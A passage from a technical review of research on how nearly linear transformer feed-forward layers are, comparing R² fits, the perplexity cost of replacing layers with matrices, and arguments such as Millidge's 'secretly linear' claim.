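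Individual values are less certain than this suggests. In the table, layer 10 of GPT-2 has an R² of 0.67 from about 15,000 tokens, but a second run with about 30,000 tokens gave 0.74. Whipp also split the data into five consecutive parts and predicted each part from a fit to the other four. The average R² was only 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If this run and the table used the same tokens, the 20% held out for the table would be the last of the five parts. But five values with that average and standard deviation can't include 0.67, so something besides the split must have differed between the runs. Most other layers varied much less between parts, and layer 2 of GPT-2 stayed at 0.996 throughout.

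Whipp's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its main survey covers only models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Errors could account for a difference of a few hundredths between two layers, but not for the broad contrasts.

### How a fit can understate or overstate linearity

Fitting a linear map by gradient descent, as many researchers would, can give a much worse fit than computing the least-squares solution exactly. For layer 1 of GPT-2, Whipp reports an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution.

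Plain gradient descent fits the map slowly because the layer's inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the inputs in one direction. Each step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in the map's weights for that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance, the error in the most variable direction grows, so that direction limits the step size for all the others. With $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, gradient descent removes the error in the most variable direction in one step, but it needs about 700 steps to halve the error in a direction with a thousandth of the variance.

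In GPT-2, the largest variance was about 30 million times the smallest, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports similar ratios, between 10 million and 100 million. Whipp's linear map needed about 50,000 steps to converge. If training had stopped at 3,000 steps, one of GPT-2's most linear layers would have seemed to be among its least linear.

The opposite mistake comes from R² itself, which gives more weight to output entries that vary more. To check for this, Whipp calculated R² separately for each of the 768 output entries and took the median. Another measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number of directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full R². An effective rank of 1 means a map that reads one input direction and writes to one output direction does nearly as well as the best linear map.

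| Layer | R² | Median R² of an output entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |

Layer 2 of GPT-2 has the highest R² of all 36 layers, but the linear fit explains only 16% of the variance of a typical output entry. The R² is high because almost all of the layer's output variance lies in one direction, and the output along that direction is approximately linear in the input. Layer 0 of Pythia has a lower R², but its output is approximately linear along many more directions.

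A single outlier with the hundredfold variance that Whipp mentions would not explain the high R² in GPT-2's early layers. If the other 767 entries each had variance 1 and an R² of 0.26, the median in layer 1, a perfectly predictable entry with variance 100 would raise the layer's R² only to 0.35. Reaching 0.95 would take a variance of about 10,600. Either the largest entry's variance is far more than a hundredfold, or several large entries move together.

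R² is by definition the right measure of how well a matrix reproduces the layer's output vector in squared distance. But a later neuron or attention layer may depend on directions in which the output varies little, and the median is a better guide to the fit in those directions.

### What the linear fit leaves out

If a ReLU neuron is active half the time and its pre-activation is Gaussian, a quadratic term accounts for 88% of the variance that a line misses. Adding a few products might therefore improve a layer's linear fit. Whipp tried this with a bilinear probe, a small layer that multiplies 16 pairs of dot products and maps the results to the output. He fixed the linear part at its least-squares solution and trained only the products, so any improvement had to come from them.

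The probe raised R² by less than 0.01 in most of the 36 layers. The largest gain was 0.13, in layer 2 of Pythia. The gain had almost no correlation (0.004) with how much variance the linear fit left unexplained. In layer 4 of llama, for example, the linear fit left 61% of the variance unexplained, and the probe recovered less than half a percentage point.

Whipp concludes that the missing part is higher-order or distributed over many directions. Distribution over many directions seems sufficient to explain it. Each of GPT-2's 3,072 neurons per layer is nonlinear along the direction of its own input weights, and even if all of them were exactly quadratic, sixteen products could capture only a small part of their sum. The same is true of llama's gated neurons, each of which contributes its own product. The negative result therefore rules out a handful of dominant products, but a quadratic approximation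 with hundreds or thousands of terms might still work well.

A related test also suggests that no small group of neurons produces most of the nonlinearity. Whipp replaced each of four layers with a small network of 768 GELU neurons, a quarter of the original number. R² rose from 0.40 with the linear map to 0.48 in layer 1 of llama, and from 0.74 to 0.77 in layer 10 of GPT-2. If a small group were responsible, the 768 new neurons should have been able to imitate it, but they recovered only a modest part of the nonlinearity. Longer training might have found a better solution.

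### Good fits that damage the model

To see how much the missing variance matters, Whipp replaced one layer at a time with its fitted matrix and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Before any replacement, perplexity was 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m. Both models are small, and OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data.

| Layer replaced | R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
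| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

Replacing Llama's first feed-forward layer with a matrix almost triples the model's perplexity, even though the matrix explains 96% of the variance in the layer's output. For layer 10, a matrix explains only 56% of the variance, but replacing the layer raises perplexity about a ninth as much. In GPT-2, a matrix explains less of the first layer's variance than in Llama, yet replacing that layer barely raises perplexity.

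In llama's first layer, the bilinear probe raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase from 76 to 43. In layer 3 it reduced the increase from 40 to 12. A part of the output that accounts for almost none of the variance can evidently matter a lot to the rest of the model. The probe helped mainly in early layers and made almost no difference from layer 4 onwards. Whipp found the same pattern on *Moby-Dick*, where replacing llama's first layer raised perplexity by 72 without the probe and by 40 with it.

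Part of the explanation may be that a typical output entry has a lower R² than the layer as a whole, only 0.68 in llama's first layer. Every later layer receives the resulting errors, and each normalises the stream before reading it, so an error that is small compared with a later stream may be large compared with an early one. This doesn't explain why GPT-2 is so much less affected, since its median R² in layers 0 and 1 is lower than llama's in layer 0.

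Whipp then fine-tuned the replacement matrices for 200 steps on Wikipedia text and left the rest of the model unchanged. Perplexity often fell below that of the unmodified model, but the fine-tuning also adapted the layer to Wikipedia text, so the drop doesn't show that the simpler layer was better. As a control, he gave the original feed-forward layer the same training. The table shows the change in perplexity from the unmodified model.

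| Layer | Matrix, no fine-tuning | Matrix, fine-tuned | Original layer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | +0.8 | −6.9 | −20.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | +4.7 | +2.0 | −20.4 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | +16.2 | −5.6 | −16.0 |

(These numbers come from the larger token sample, so the first column differs slightly from the previous table. Whipp's text attaches the increase of 0.8 to layer 2 of GPT-2 at one point, as evidence that its R² of 0.996 is meaningful, but his results table assigns it to layer 1.)

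The last two columns differ by 10 to 22 points. For layer 1 of GPT-2, the matrix at first does almost as well as the original layer, but the original then improves far more with the same training. A matrix can approximate this layer's effect on the text fairly well but lack its capacity to learn something new. The small network of 768 GELU neurons came much closer to the original for this layer, at −17.3, so a modest number of nonlinear neurons restored most of that capacity.

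### Larger and newer models

Whipp also tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a model with gated neurons and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. R² was between 0.04 and 0.07, far lower than in any layer of the smaller models. For the median output entry, R² was negative (−0.02 in the early layer and −0.21 in the deep one), so the fit did worse than always guessing the average.

A negative R² suggests that the sample is too small, as well as that the layer is far from linear. With unlimited data, the best linear fit would do at least as well as always predicting the average output, because that prediction is itself a linear fit. With limited data, a regression also fits accidental patterns that new tokens don't share. With 15,000 tokens, the smaller of Whipp's usual sample sizes, and a fifth of them set aside for testing, an output with no linear relation to 2,048 Gaussian inputs would get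 an R² of about −0.2 on new tokens. The true R² in TinyLlama may therefore be closer to 0.1 or 0.2. The same correction is small for the 768-entry models, where it would raise the lowest value from 0.22 to about 0.27. Whipp treats the TinyLlama numbers as a rough indication.

These low values are expected for gated neurons, whose R² under Gaussian assumptions is often well below 0.3. Replacing one of the two layers with a matrix raised TinyLlama's perplexity from 19.8 by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, so a model can still perform reasonably well when the matrix explains almost none of the layer's variance.

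For Mistral 7B, a larger model with gated neurons, Salfati reports an R² that rises with depth, from 0.17 in the first block to 0.45 in the sixth, 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. He interprets this as early blocks building features and late blocks refining them almost linearly. These values are for whole blocks, including attention, but they exclude the incoming residual stream. Three features of the method make them hard to compare with Whipp's.

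Salfati's R² doesn't subtract the average from the output, so a block that adds nearly the same vector to every token can get a high score even if none of its variation is predictable. He also fitted the maps to 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of entries in the stream, and calculated R² on those same tokens. With that many tokens, an ordinary regression would reach about 0.5 on pure noise. His penalty on large weights limits this overfitting, but it also reduces the fit more where the inputs are small. If the stream grows with depth in Mistral as it does in GPT-2 XL, and he used the same penalty for all blocks, this alone would make later blocks look more linear.

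The effect of such choices is visible in GPT-2, where Salfati reports an R² of about 0.95 for every block, while Whipp's values for the feed-forward layers go as low as 0.22. Including attention might explain some of the difference, but there is no reason to think it would make a strongly nonlinear layer look uniformly linear. I would not use the Mistral numbers as evidence about feed-forward layers until someone has repeated the measurement with centred outputs and new tokens.

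In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced parts of Mistral-7B with linear maps and measured average accuracy on eight reasoning and knowledge tests. The original model scored 70.2%. Accuracy was 68.3% with 12 attention layers replaced and 49.4% with 12 whole blocks replaced, which suggests that feed-forward layers are harder to replace than attention layers. However, replacing a whole block removes more of the model, and the paper doesn't report R² for feed-forward layers. Replacing 12 blocks with linear maps still worked better than deleting 12 blocks outright, which lowered accuracy to 37.3%.

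Transcoders provide indirect evidence that newer feed-forward layers also contain a useful linear part. A transcoder is a wide auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward layer but uses only a few of its neurons for each token, which makes it easier to interpret. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output. With 32 active neurons per token in Pythia-160M, replacing the layer with the transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23% without the linear path and 0.73% with it. With 64 active neurons, the increases were 1.46% without the path and 0.59% with it.

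So the linear path captures part of the layer's output that the sparse neurons approximate badly. This doesn't show that the layer is mostly linear, because on any one token a few active neurons can write in only a few directions, and adding even a weak linear component spread over hundreds of directions would improve the fit. Paulo and colleagues also tested the version with a linear path on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but reported no results without the path for those models. They leave the comparison between the learned path and the best linear fit for future work.

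### From layers to single neurons

If we replace every neuron's activation with a straight-line function of its dot-product score, the layer becomes a matrix plus a constant. Least squares finds the best matrix and constant for the sampled tokens, so the layer's R² is the most output variance that any such replacement can explain. In layer 8 of GPT-2, that limit is about a quarter. Multiplying input weights by output weights is one such replacement, and usually not the best one.

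We can't tell from a low value which neurons are nonlinear, or how many. Neurons with long output weight vectors and widely varying activations affect the value more, and a minority of them could be responsible for most of the unexplained variance.

A high R² for the layer is much weaker evidence that its individual neurons are linear. Nonlinear neurons can cancel each other's curvature, as in the pair with opposite weights described earlier. The matrix can also use information that earlier layers wrote to the stream but that a neuron's own input weights don't read. When the effective rank is 1, as in layer 2 of GPT-2, the high R² may have little to do with most of the neurons, because a single linear neuron also reads one direction and writes to another. In principle, one such neuron with a huge output could give the layer an R² of 0.996 even if the other 3,071 were arbitrarily nonlinear,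 provided that their combined output was comparatively small.

Layer 0 of Pythia is the strongest case for broad linearity, since hundreds of directions contribute and the typical output entry has an R² of 0.89. But cancellation between neurons could explain part of this result. Testing this would require recording the activations inside the layer as well as its inputs and outputs.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, recorded the pre-activations of individual neurons in four larger models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, BLOOMZ-7B1 and LLaMA2-7B. They wanted to save computation by treating each neuron as linear over its most common pre-activations. On average, 65% of a neuron's pre-activations fell within 18% to 21% of the range between its smallest and largest. They call this distribution highly skewed and give it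 as the reason a linear approximation should work.

The concentration is only slightly greater than a normal distribution would produce. Hu and colleagues used 20,000 tokens per dataset. A sample of 20,000 values from a normal distribution typically spans about 8 standard deviations, and the middle 65% of the values span 1.9 of them, or 23% of the range. How close a GELU neuron is to linear depends on how wide its common input range is compared with the region where GELU bends, and we can't work that out from a percentage of the neuron's own range.

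Hu and colleagues' second finding is more useful because it is direct evidence that neurons within a layer can differ greatly in how well a line fits them, which a single R² for the layer wouldn't show. For a random sample of neurons in one layer of Falcon-7B, they fitted a line to each neuron's activation function over the range containing 85% of its inputs. The average squared error differed between neurons by a factor of almost a thousand. But they didn't divide the error by the variance of the activation, so their results can't be converted into an R² for each neuron. A neuron whose inputs barely vary has a tiny error even if most of the variation in its activation is nonlinear.

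The fitted range also leaves out the rarest 15% of inputs, where many neurons produce their largest activations. Their system predicts when a neuron's input will fall outside this range and computes the original function instead. The system needs this fallback, because when they made GELU linear for all inputs throughout Falcon-7B, the model's accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero.

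## What does a model lose when its feed-forward layers are made linear?

Replacing any one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Large with a matrix raises perplexity by less than 4%. In five other models, replacing the worst measured layer raises it by between 12% and more than 500%, and the damage grows quickly when researchers replace several layers at once. A small rise doesn't show that a layer was linear, because deleting the layer might have done no more harm. Nearly all of this evidence is about whole layers, not single neurons.

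### One layer at a time

Peter Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* is the broadest survey, covering two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. For each feed-forward layer, Balogh recorded the normalised inputs and the outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He fitted a matrix and a constant to map inputs to outputs, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. He then replaced the layer with this fit, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

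| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer to replace | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513% |

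Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where linearization degrades the model by less than 4%, but he reports such layers for only four of the six models. He tested only a few layers of the other two, so he may have missed layers where the damage is smaller. The table also omits layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium, where he calls the damage catastrophic but gives no figure.

He suggests that making GPT-2's feed-forward layers linear hurts performance less because they run after attention, whereas Pythia's run in parallel with it and so have to do more on their own. This may be right, but the two families also differ in other ways.

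The 513% for Pythia-2.8B may be largely an artefact of the fit. Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives the stream before any attention layer has changed it, and the stream contains no information about position, so the layer's input depends only on which token it is. Ten thousand tokens of Wikipedia text contain perhaps two or three thousand *different* tokens, and the stream has 2,560 entries. A regression with about as many distinct examples as inputs can fit those examples almost perfectly and still be very inaccurate on other tokens. A large penalty would prevent this, but Balogh's was small. The smaller Pythia models have 768 to 2,048 entries, and the increase from replacing their first layer is only 10% to 27%. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, because attention and position make the input different each time a token occurs. Repeating the fit with a few hundred thousand tokens would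 show how much of the 513% remains.

Whipp also replaced layers of Pythia-160M with matrices, and the results give another reason for caution. Replacing layer 2 raised perplexity by 56 points in Whipp's study and by about 53 in Balogh's, but replacing layer 0 raised it by 52 points in Whipp's and about 8 in Balogh's. The contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia is large enough to hold despite such differences, but the figure for any single layer may be unreliable.

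### Choosing between the layer and the matrix

Balogh also trained a gate that chooses, separately for each token, between the original layer and its linear substitute. (It is unrelated to the gates inside gated neurons.) He first computed the cost of the substitute for each token,

$$\delta=L_{\text{linear}}-L_{\text{original}}$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input, trained to separate tokens with below-median $\delta$ from the rest.

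The gate is a poor classifier. In GPT-2 Medium its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and gates with more parameters did no better overall. Even so, gates in the GPT-2 models sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

This is possible because a few tokens account for most of the increase in loss. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was 0.003, which makes the correct token 0.3% less likely. The 95th percentile was 0.45, which makes it 36% less likely. The 5% of tokens with the largest $\delta$ therefore add at least $0.05\times0.45=0.0225$ to the average loss, or 2.3% to perplexity. Balogh reports that replacing a layer raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5% for layers 2 to 15, so these tokens account for about the whole increase. On the other 95% of tokens, increases and decreases in loss roughly cancel, so a gate that avoids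 linearizing the layer on even some of the top 5% is useful.

However, a rise of less than 1% is not impressive by itself. If using the matrix for every token causes a 2% rise, using it for a random 40% of tokens should cause a rise of only about 0.8%. Balogh reports no such control, but we can estimate one for layer 0 by assuming that the individual tokens' contributions to the rise add up.

| Model, layer 0 | Matrix for all tokens | Share the gate sends to the matrix | Rise with the gate | Expected rise with a coin flip |
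|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.43% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18.0% | 1.57% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 34.9% | 1.29% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 0.13% | 2.0% |

The gate roughly halves the performance loss in the first three models and reduces it by much more in Pythia-1B, although there it uses the matrix for only one token in twelve.

Balogh found that 13 properties of a token, including its frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in $\delta$. He had initially suspected that function words such as "the" were the tokens with high $\delta$. A fixed list of tokens that need the nonlinear layer would not help either. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ in layer 12 was above 0.05 in one sample of Wikipedia. Of the 149 that he found again in other articles, only 47 were still above 0.05, and for 40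 the matrix now did better than the original layer. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.04, and on passages of fiction it was −0.06.

He concludes that the context determines this instead, which goes beyond his evidence. In layer 12, a gate that received only the token's embedding had an AUC of 0.568, and a gate that received only what the context had added had an AUC of 0.575, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The list was also noisy, because a token could qualify after only ten occurrences, and a single occurrence with a $\delta$ of 0.5 could then raise its average to the threshold.

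### Were some nonlinear layers harmful?

In 4 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, the gated version had slightly lower perplexity than the original model. Balogh infers that the nonlinear layers were hurting predictions there. But the largest improvement was 0.10%. He picked the best of four gates for each layer and measured perplexity on 12,000 tokens, so chance could easily produce gains this small.

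A fine-tuning experiment gives much larger improvements. Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with fixed matrices and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. He then compared longer training of this model with ordinary fine-tuning of the original and with a gated version, which brought back the four original layers and trained gates to mix their outputs with those of the matrices. (Two of the perplexities below are our conversions from his percentages.)

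| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | |
| Four linear layers, no fine-tuning | 27.09 | +17.9% |
| Four linear layers, 2,000 steps | 20.64 | −10.2% |
| Four linear layers, longer training | 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Original layers, ordinary fine-tuning | 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture | 19.00 | −17.3% |

I think this comparison shows that the nonlinear parts of the four layers helped slightly, though surprisingly little once the rest of the model had adapted. Balogh instead takes it as confirmation that the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". But the test text is also from Wikipedia, so most of the improvement comes from training on similar text, and ordinary fine-tuning improved the original model more. Even after longer training, the model with four linear layers had a perplexity about 1.5% higher than the fine-tuned original.

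The gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 3%. On average, the gates gave the original layer a weight of 0.36 and the matrix the rest. This is some evidence that a mixture can work better than the original layer alone. But the mixture adds a matrix and a share of 262,000 trained gate parameters to the original layer, so its success can't show that the nonlinear part did harm. A better control would give the fine-tuned original an equally large trainable addition. The result also comes from only one model.

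The linear layers did worse on text from outside Wikipedia. On Lambada, a set of passages from fiction, replacing the four layers raised perplexity by 37% before any fine-tuning, about twice the increase on Wikipedia. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, perplexity was 39% above the original. Nearly all of this increase was there before fine-tuning started, although Balogh attributes it to the model specialising in Wikipedia text. Matrices fitted to one kind of text seem to be worse substitutes on another.

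### Replacing many layers

Making the four layers linear together raises perplexity more than their individual effects suggest. If the individual increases of 1.6% to 2.5% compounded independently, the total would be 7% to 10%, but Balogh measured 17.9%. For the twelve layers from 4 to 15, the same calculation gives 21% to 34%, but he measured 246%. He used different test samples for some of these figures, but that can't account for a gap this large.

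One likely reason is that each matrix is accurate only for inputs like those it was fitted to, and making the earlier layers linear changes the inputs to the later ones. The remaining nonlinear layers may also compensate for one linear layer but not for twelve.

Fine-tuning recovers some of the lost performance. When Balogh replaced the feed-forward layers with linear ones one at a time, training for 50 steps after each replacement, perplexity returned to its original value at five linear layers, was 21% above it at eight, and was 72% above it at twelve. The unmodified model would presumably also have improved with the extra training, so the first five replacements, which he describes as free, still lost a little performance.

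Damage also compounds when researchers remove whole transformer blocks, including attention. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) finds that removing nearby blocks together usually does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, and that this effect fades over a distance of three to six layers. If a fitted linear map replaces the missing blocks, the best choice becomes removing consecutive blocks, since one map can account for their joint effect.

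Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, used such a map to shorten several models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They removed $n$ consecutive blocks after block $i$ and looked for a matrix $T$ such that

$$Y_i+M_iT\approx L_{i+n}$$

where $M_i$ is the output of the last feed-forward layer before the gap, $Y_i$ is the stream to which that layer adds its output, and $L_{i+n}$ is the stream after the removed blocks. $T$ can be multiplied into the feed-forward layer's output weights, so the shortened model needs no extra parameters. The existing stream $Y_i$ passes through unchanged, and the matrix only has to supply a correction.

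Removing a quarter of Llama 2 7B, with no further training, lowered its average score on ten tests from 45.3 to 41.9. Shopkhoev and colleagues describe this as keeping 92.5% of the original performance. That figure overstates what the model kept, because guessing already earns a substantial score on many multiple-choice tests. The losses were uneven. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 71 to 59, while scores on two reading tests rose slightly. A competing method that deletes blocks and then fine-tunes the model scored 40.9, so deletion followed by some training can preserve most of what the matrix does.

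Hu and colleagues changed all the feed-forward layers at once and nothing else. Their system approximates each neuron with its own line, but computes the original function when an input is unusual. To remove more of the feed-forward parameters, the system has to use the lines for more inputs. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | 50% of parameters removed | 70% removed | 80% removed |
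|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| Falcon2-11B | 5.2 | | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 387 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.4 | 19.3 | 39.9 | 313 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

In Falcon-7B, a linear function can replace each neuron over most of its inputs with little damage, as long as the system still computes the exceptions. Perplexity then doubles between 50% and 80%, so the less common inputs matter a lot. GPT-2 XL deteriorates sooner, although making any one layer linear degraded the smaller GPT-2 Large by less than 4%.

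OPT's result appears perfect because its ReLU neurons are almost always off, which makes the fitted line flat at zero. The method would fail if it used that line for tokens on which the neurons are active.

### Training without activation functions

Researchers who work on encrypted inference have a practical reason to remove activation functions, because nonlinear steps are very slow when a model processes a user's text without decrypting it. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* attributes 49% of the running time and 59% of the communication to GELU and layer normalisation.

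In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 small from scratch on code. The standard model, which uses GELU, had a perplexity of 2.69. Replacing GELU with ReLU raised perplexity by 2.5%, and removing the activation function raised it by about 26%. Without an activation function, all twelve feed-forward layers are exactly linear, and only attention and layer normalisation are nonlinear.

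A loss of 26% is substantial, but much smaller than the damage from making many layers linear after training. The rest of the network can evidently learn to partly compensate during training, so the result is weak evidence about how linear the layers of an ordinary model are.

Jha and Reagen then removed layer normalisation as well. Training collapsed until they added learned scaling factors, after which perplexity was 3.48. Deleting six of the later feed-forward layers, half the total, raised it only to 3.54, so those layers contributed almost nothing even in a model whose feed-forward layers were all linear. The early layers were still needed, because training became unstable without them.

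In another experiment, without layer normalisation, the model learned the slope of its activation function for negative inputs during training. A slope of 1 would make every neuron exactly linear, and a slope of 0 would make it a ReLU. The slope ended up close to 0 in all layers.

### Linear or unimportant?

Suppose that replacing either of two layers with a matrix raises perplexity by 2%. If we instead replace each layer with its average output, so that it adds the same vector for every token, perplexity rises by 3% for one layer and triples for the other. The matrix does almost everything that matters in the second layer. In the first, it recovers only a third of a contribution that was tiny to begin with. In terms of the loss, the share that the matrix recovers is

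$$1-\frac{\ln(P_{\text{linear}}/P_{\text{original}})}{\ln(P_{\text{mean}}/P_{\text{original}})}$$

where each $P$ is a perplexity. The average output is the right baseline because it is itself a linear fit, one with a slope of zero. Deleting the layer is a cruder control. It also takes away a constant vector that later layers may rely on, which can make the matrix look better than it should.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports neither control, so the small drop in GPT-2's performance when its feed-forward layers are made linear could mean that these layers are already close to linear, that no single layer matters much, or both.

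In a follow-up paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) set the output of GPT-2 small's last feed-forward layer to zero on 500,000 tokens, which raised perplexity by 16.9%, from 32.3 to 37.7. Making the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium linear had raised perplexity by 12.3%. If the two models were alike, the linear replacement would avoid only about a quarter of the increase caused by deletion. The models differ, so this comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that a linear layer can be a poor substitute even when perplexity rises modestly.

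The effect of deleting the layer also varied between tokens. Balogh grouped tokens by how many of seven usually active neurons were on. Deleting the layer raised perplexity by 43% for tokens with none of the seven active, compared with 10% for tokens with all seven active. He suggests that a model could skip the layer when all seven are active because its output is then mostly noise, but the 10% rise seems inconsistent with that.

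He also deleted a single neuron that was active on 81% of the tokens where the linear fit was worst and on only 0.4% of those where it was best. Perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, so a neuron can be a good indicator of where a layer is nonlinear and still contribute almost nothing to the prediction by itself.

Deleting feed-forward layers can even improve a model's predictions. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) set feed-forward outputs to zero in Gemma 4, which processes images as well as text, and measured the average loss on 80 answers. Deleting layers 19 to 21 raised the loss from 0.65 to 1.33 when done for text tokens, but only to 0.70 when done for image tokens. Deleting layers 28 to 30 for image tokens lowered it to 0.61. These results come from one task, and they don't show whether the layers are linear. Replacing layers 28 to 30 with a matrix might well have seemed harmless on those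 tokens, regardless of what the layers compute.

In Mistral-7B, the linear maps that Erdogan and colleagues used to replace 12 whole blocks recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost by deleting 12 blocks. This is a rough comparison that assumes the two methods removed equally important blocks.

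## Why would training produce layers that are nearly linear?

Most proposed reasons explain why features might correspond to directions in the residual stream, which could be true even if neurons were strongly nonlinear. The few that apply to neurons are weak. The limited evidence from training itself suggests that layers start out fairly linear and mostly become less so.

### The "secretly linear" argument

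Beren Millidge (2023), in *DL models are secretly linear*, argued that the representations inside neural networks are almost completely linear. His evidence is mostly that simple arithmetic on a network's internals works. Adding a fixed vector inside an image generator can put sunglasses on a face, for example, and averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point gives a working model. None of his examples measures a neuron or a feed-forward layer. He gives six possible reasons for the linearity:

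| Reason | What it would make linear | Does it apply to neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural concepts combine by addition | Features | No |
| Training favours simple functions, and linear functions are simple | Any part of the network | Yes |
| Linear representations generalise and compress well | Features | Only indirectly |
| Linear functions are easier to learn, and ReLU and GELU are almost linear | Neurons and layers | Yes |
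| Large networks stay close to their starting weights | The output as a function of the *weights* | No |
| Researchers notice only linear structure | Nothing, since the linearity would be an illusion | It is a reason for doubt |

Readers of a forum copy of Millidge's post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, asked what was supposed to be linear, and with respect to what. One suggested comparing $f(kx)$ with $kf(x)$ and $f(x+y)$ with $f(x)+f(y)$ on real data. Millidge replied that he meant only the space between a nonlinear encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a nonlinear decoder, which turns the vector into the output. This space is approximately linear in that adding or scaling vectors adds or scales the features they stand for. He did not mean the map from a network's input to its output, which is clearly nonlinear. He guessed that networks are about 90%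 linear in this sense but called the number completely uncalibrated.

In a transformer, the feed-forward layers are part of the encoder and the decoder, so Millidge's claim allows them to be as nonlinear as they like. Linear features may even require nonlinear layers. Suppose two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each either 0 or 1, and a later layer needs to know whether exactly one of them is present. Two ReLU neurons can compute

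$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2-f_1)$$

and write the answer to the stream in a direction of its own, where later layers can read it with a dot product. A linear layer can't do this, because anything that a dot product can read after a linear layer, another dot product could already read before it. If each feature is present on a random half of all tokens, the best linear fit to this computation has an R² of 0.

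### Do simplicity and easy learning favour linear neurons?

A preference for simple functions would favour linear neurons only if a linear function were sufficient. Whipp also found that GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have their near-linear layers at different depths, even though they use the same activation function. A preference for simple functions doesn't explain this difference, because any general tendency of training should affect both models.

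Millidge argues that gradient descent struggles with strongly nonlinear functions because they are poorly conditioned, meaning that the loss is far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. One commenter supported this with an anecdote about a plain network that failed to learn whether the number of ones among five bits was odd or even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so this is an extreme case and weak evidence about a function as mild as ReLU. Linear functions can be poorly conditioned too, as the slow training of Whipp's linear map showed.

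Whether ReLU and GELU are almost linear depends on their inputs. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* argues, like Millidge, that GELU is mostly linear, because it is close to its input above 1 and close to zero below −3. But GELU has different slopes in these two ranges, so a neuron with inputs in both is not linear. Similarly, a ReLU neuron that is rarely active is far from linear over all tokens.

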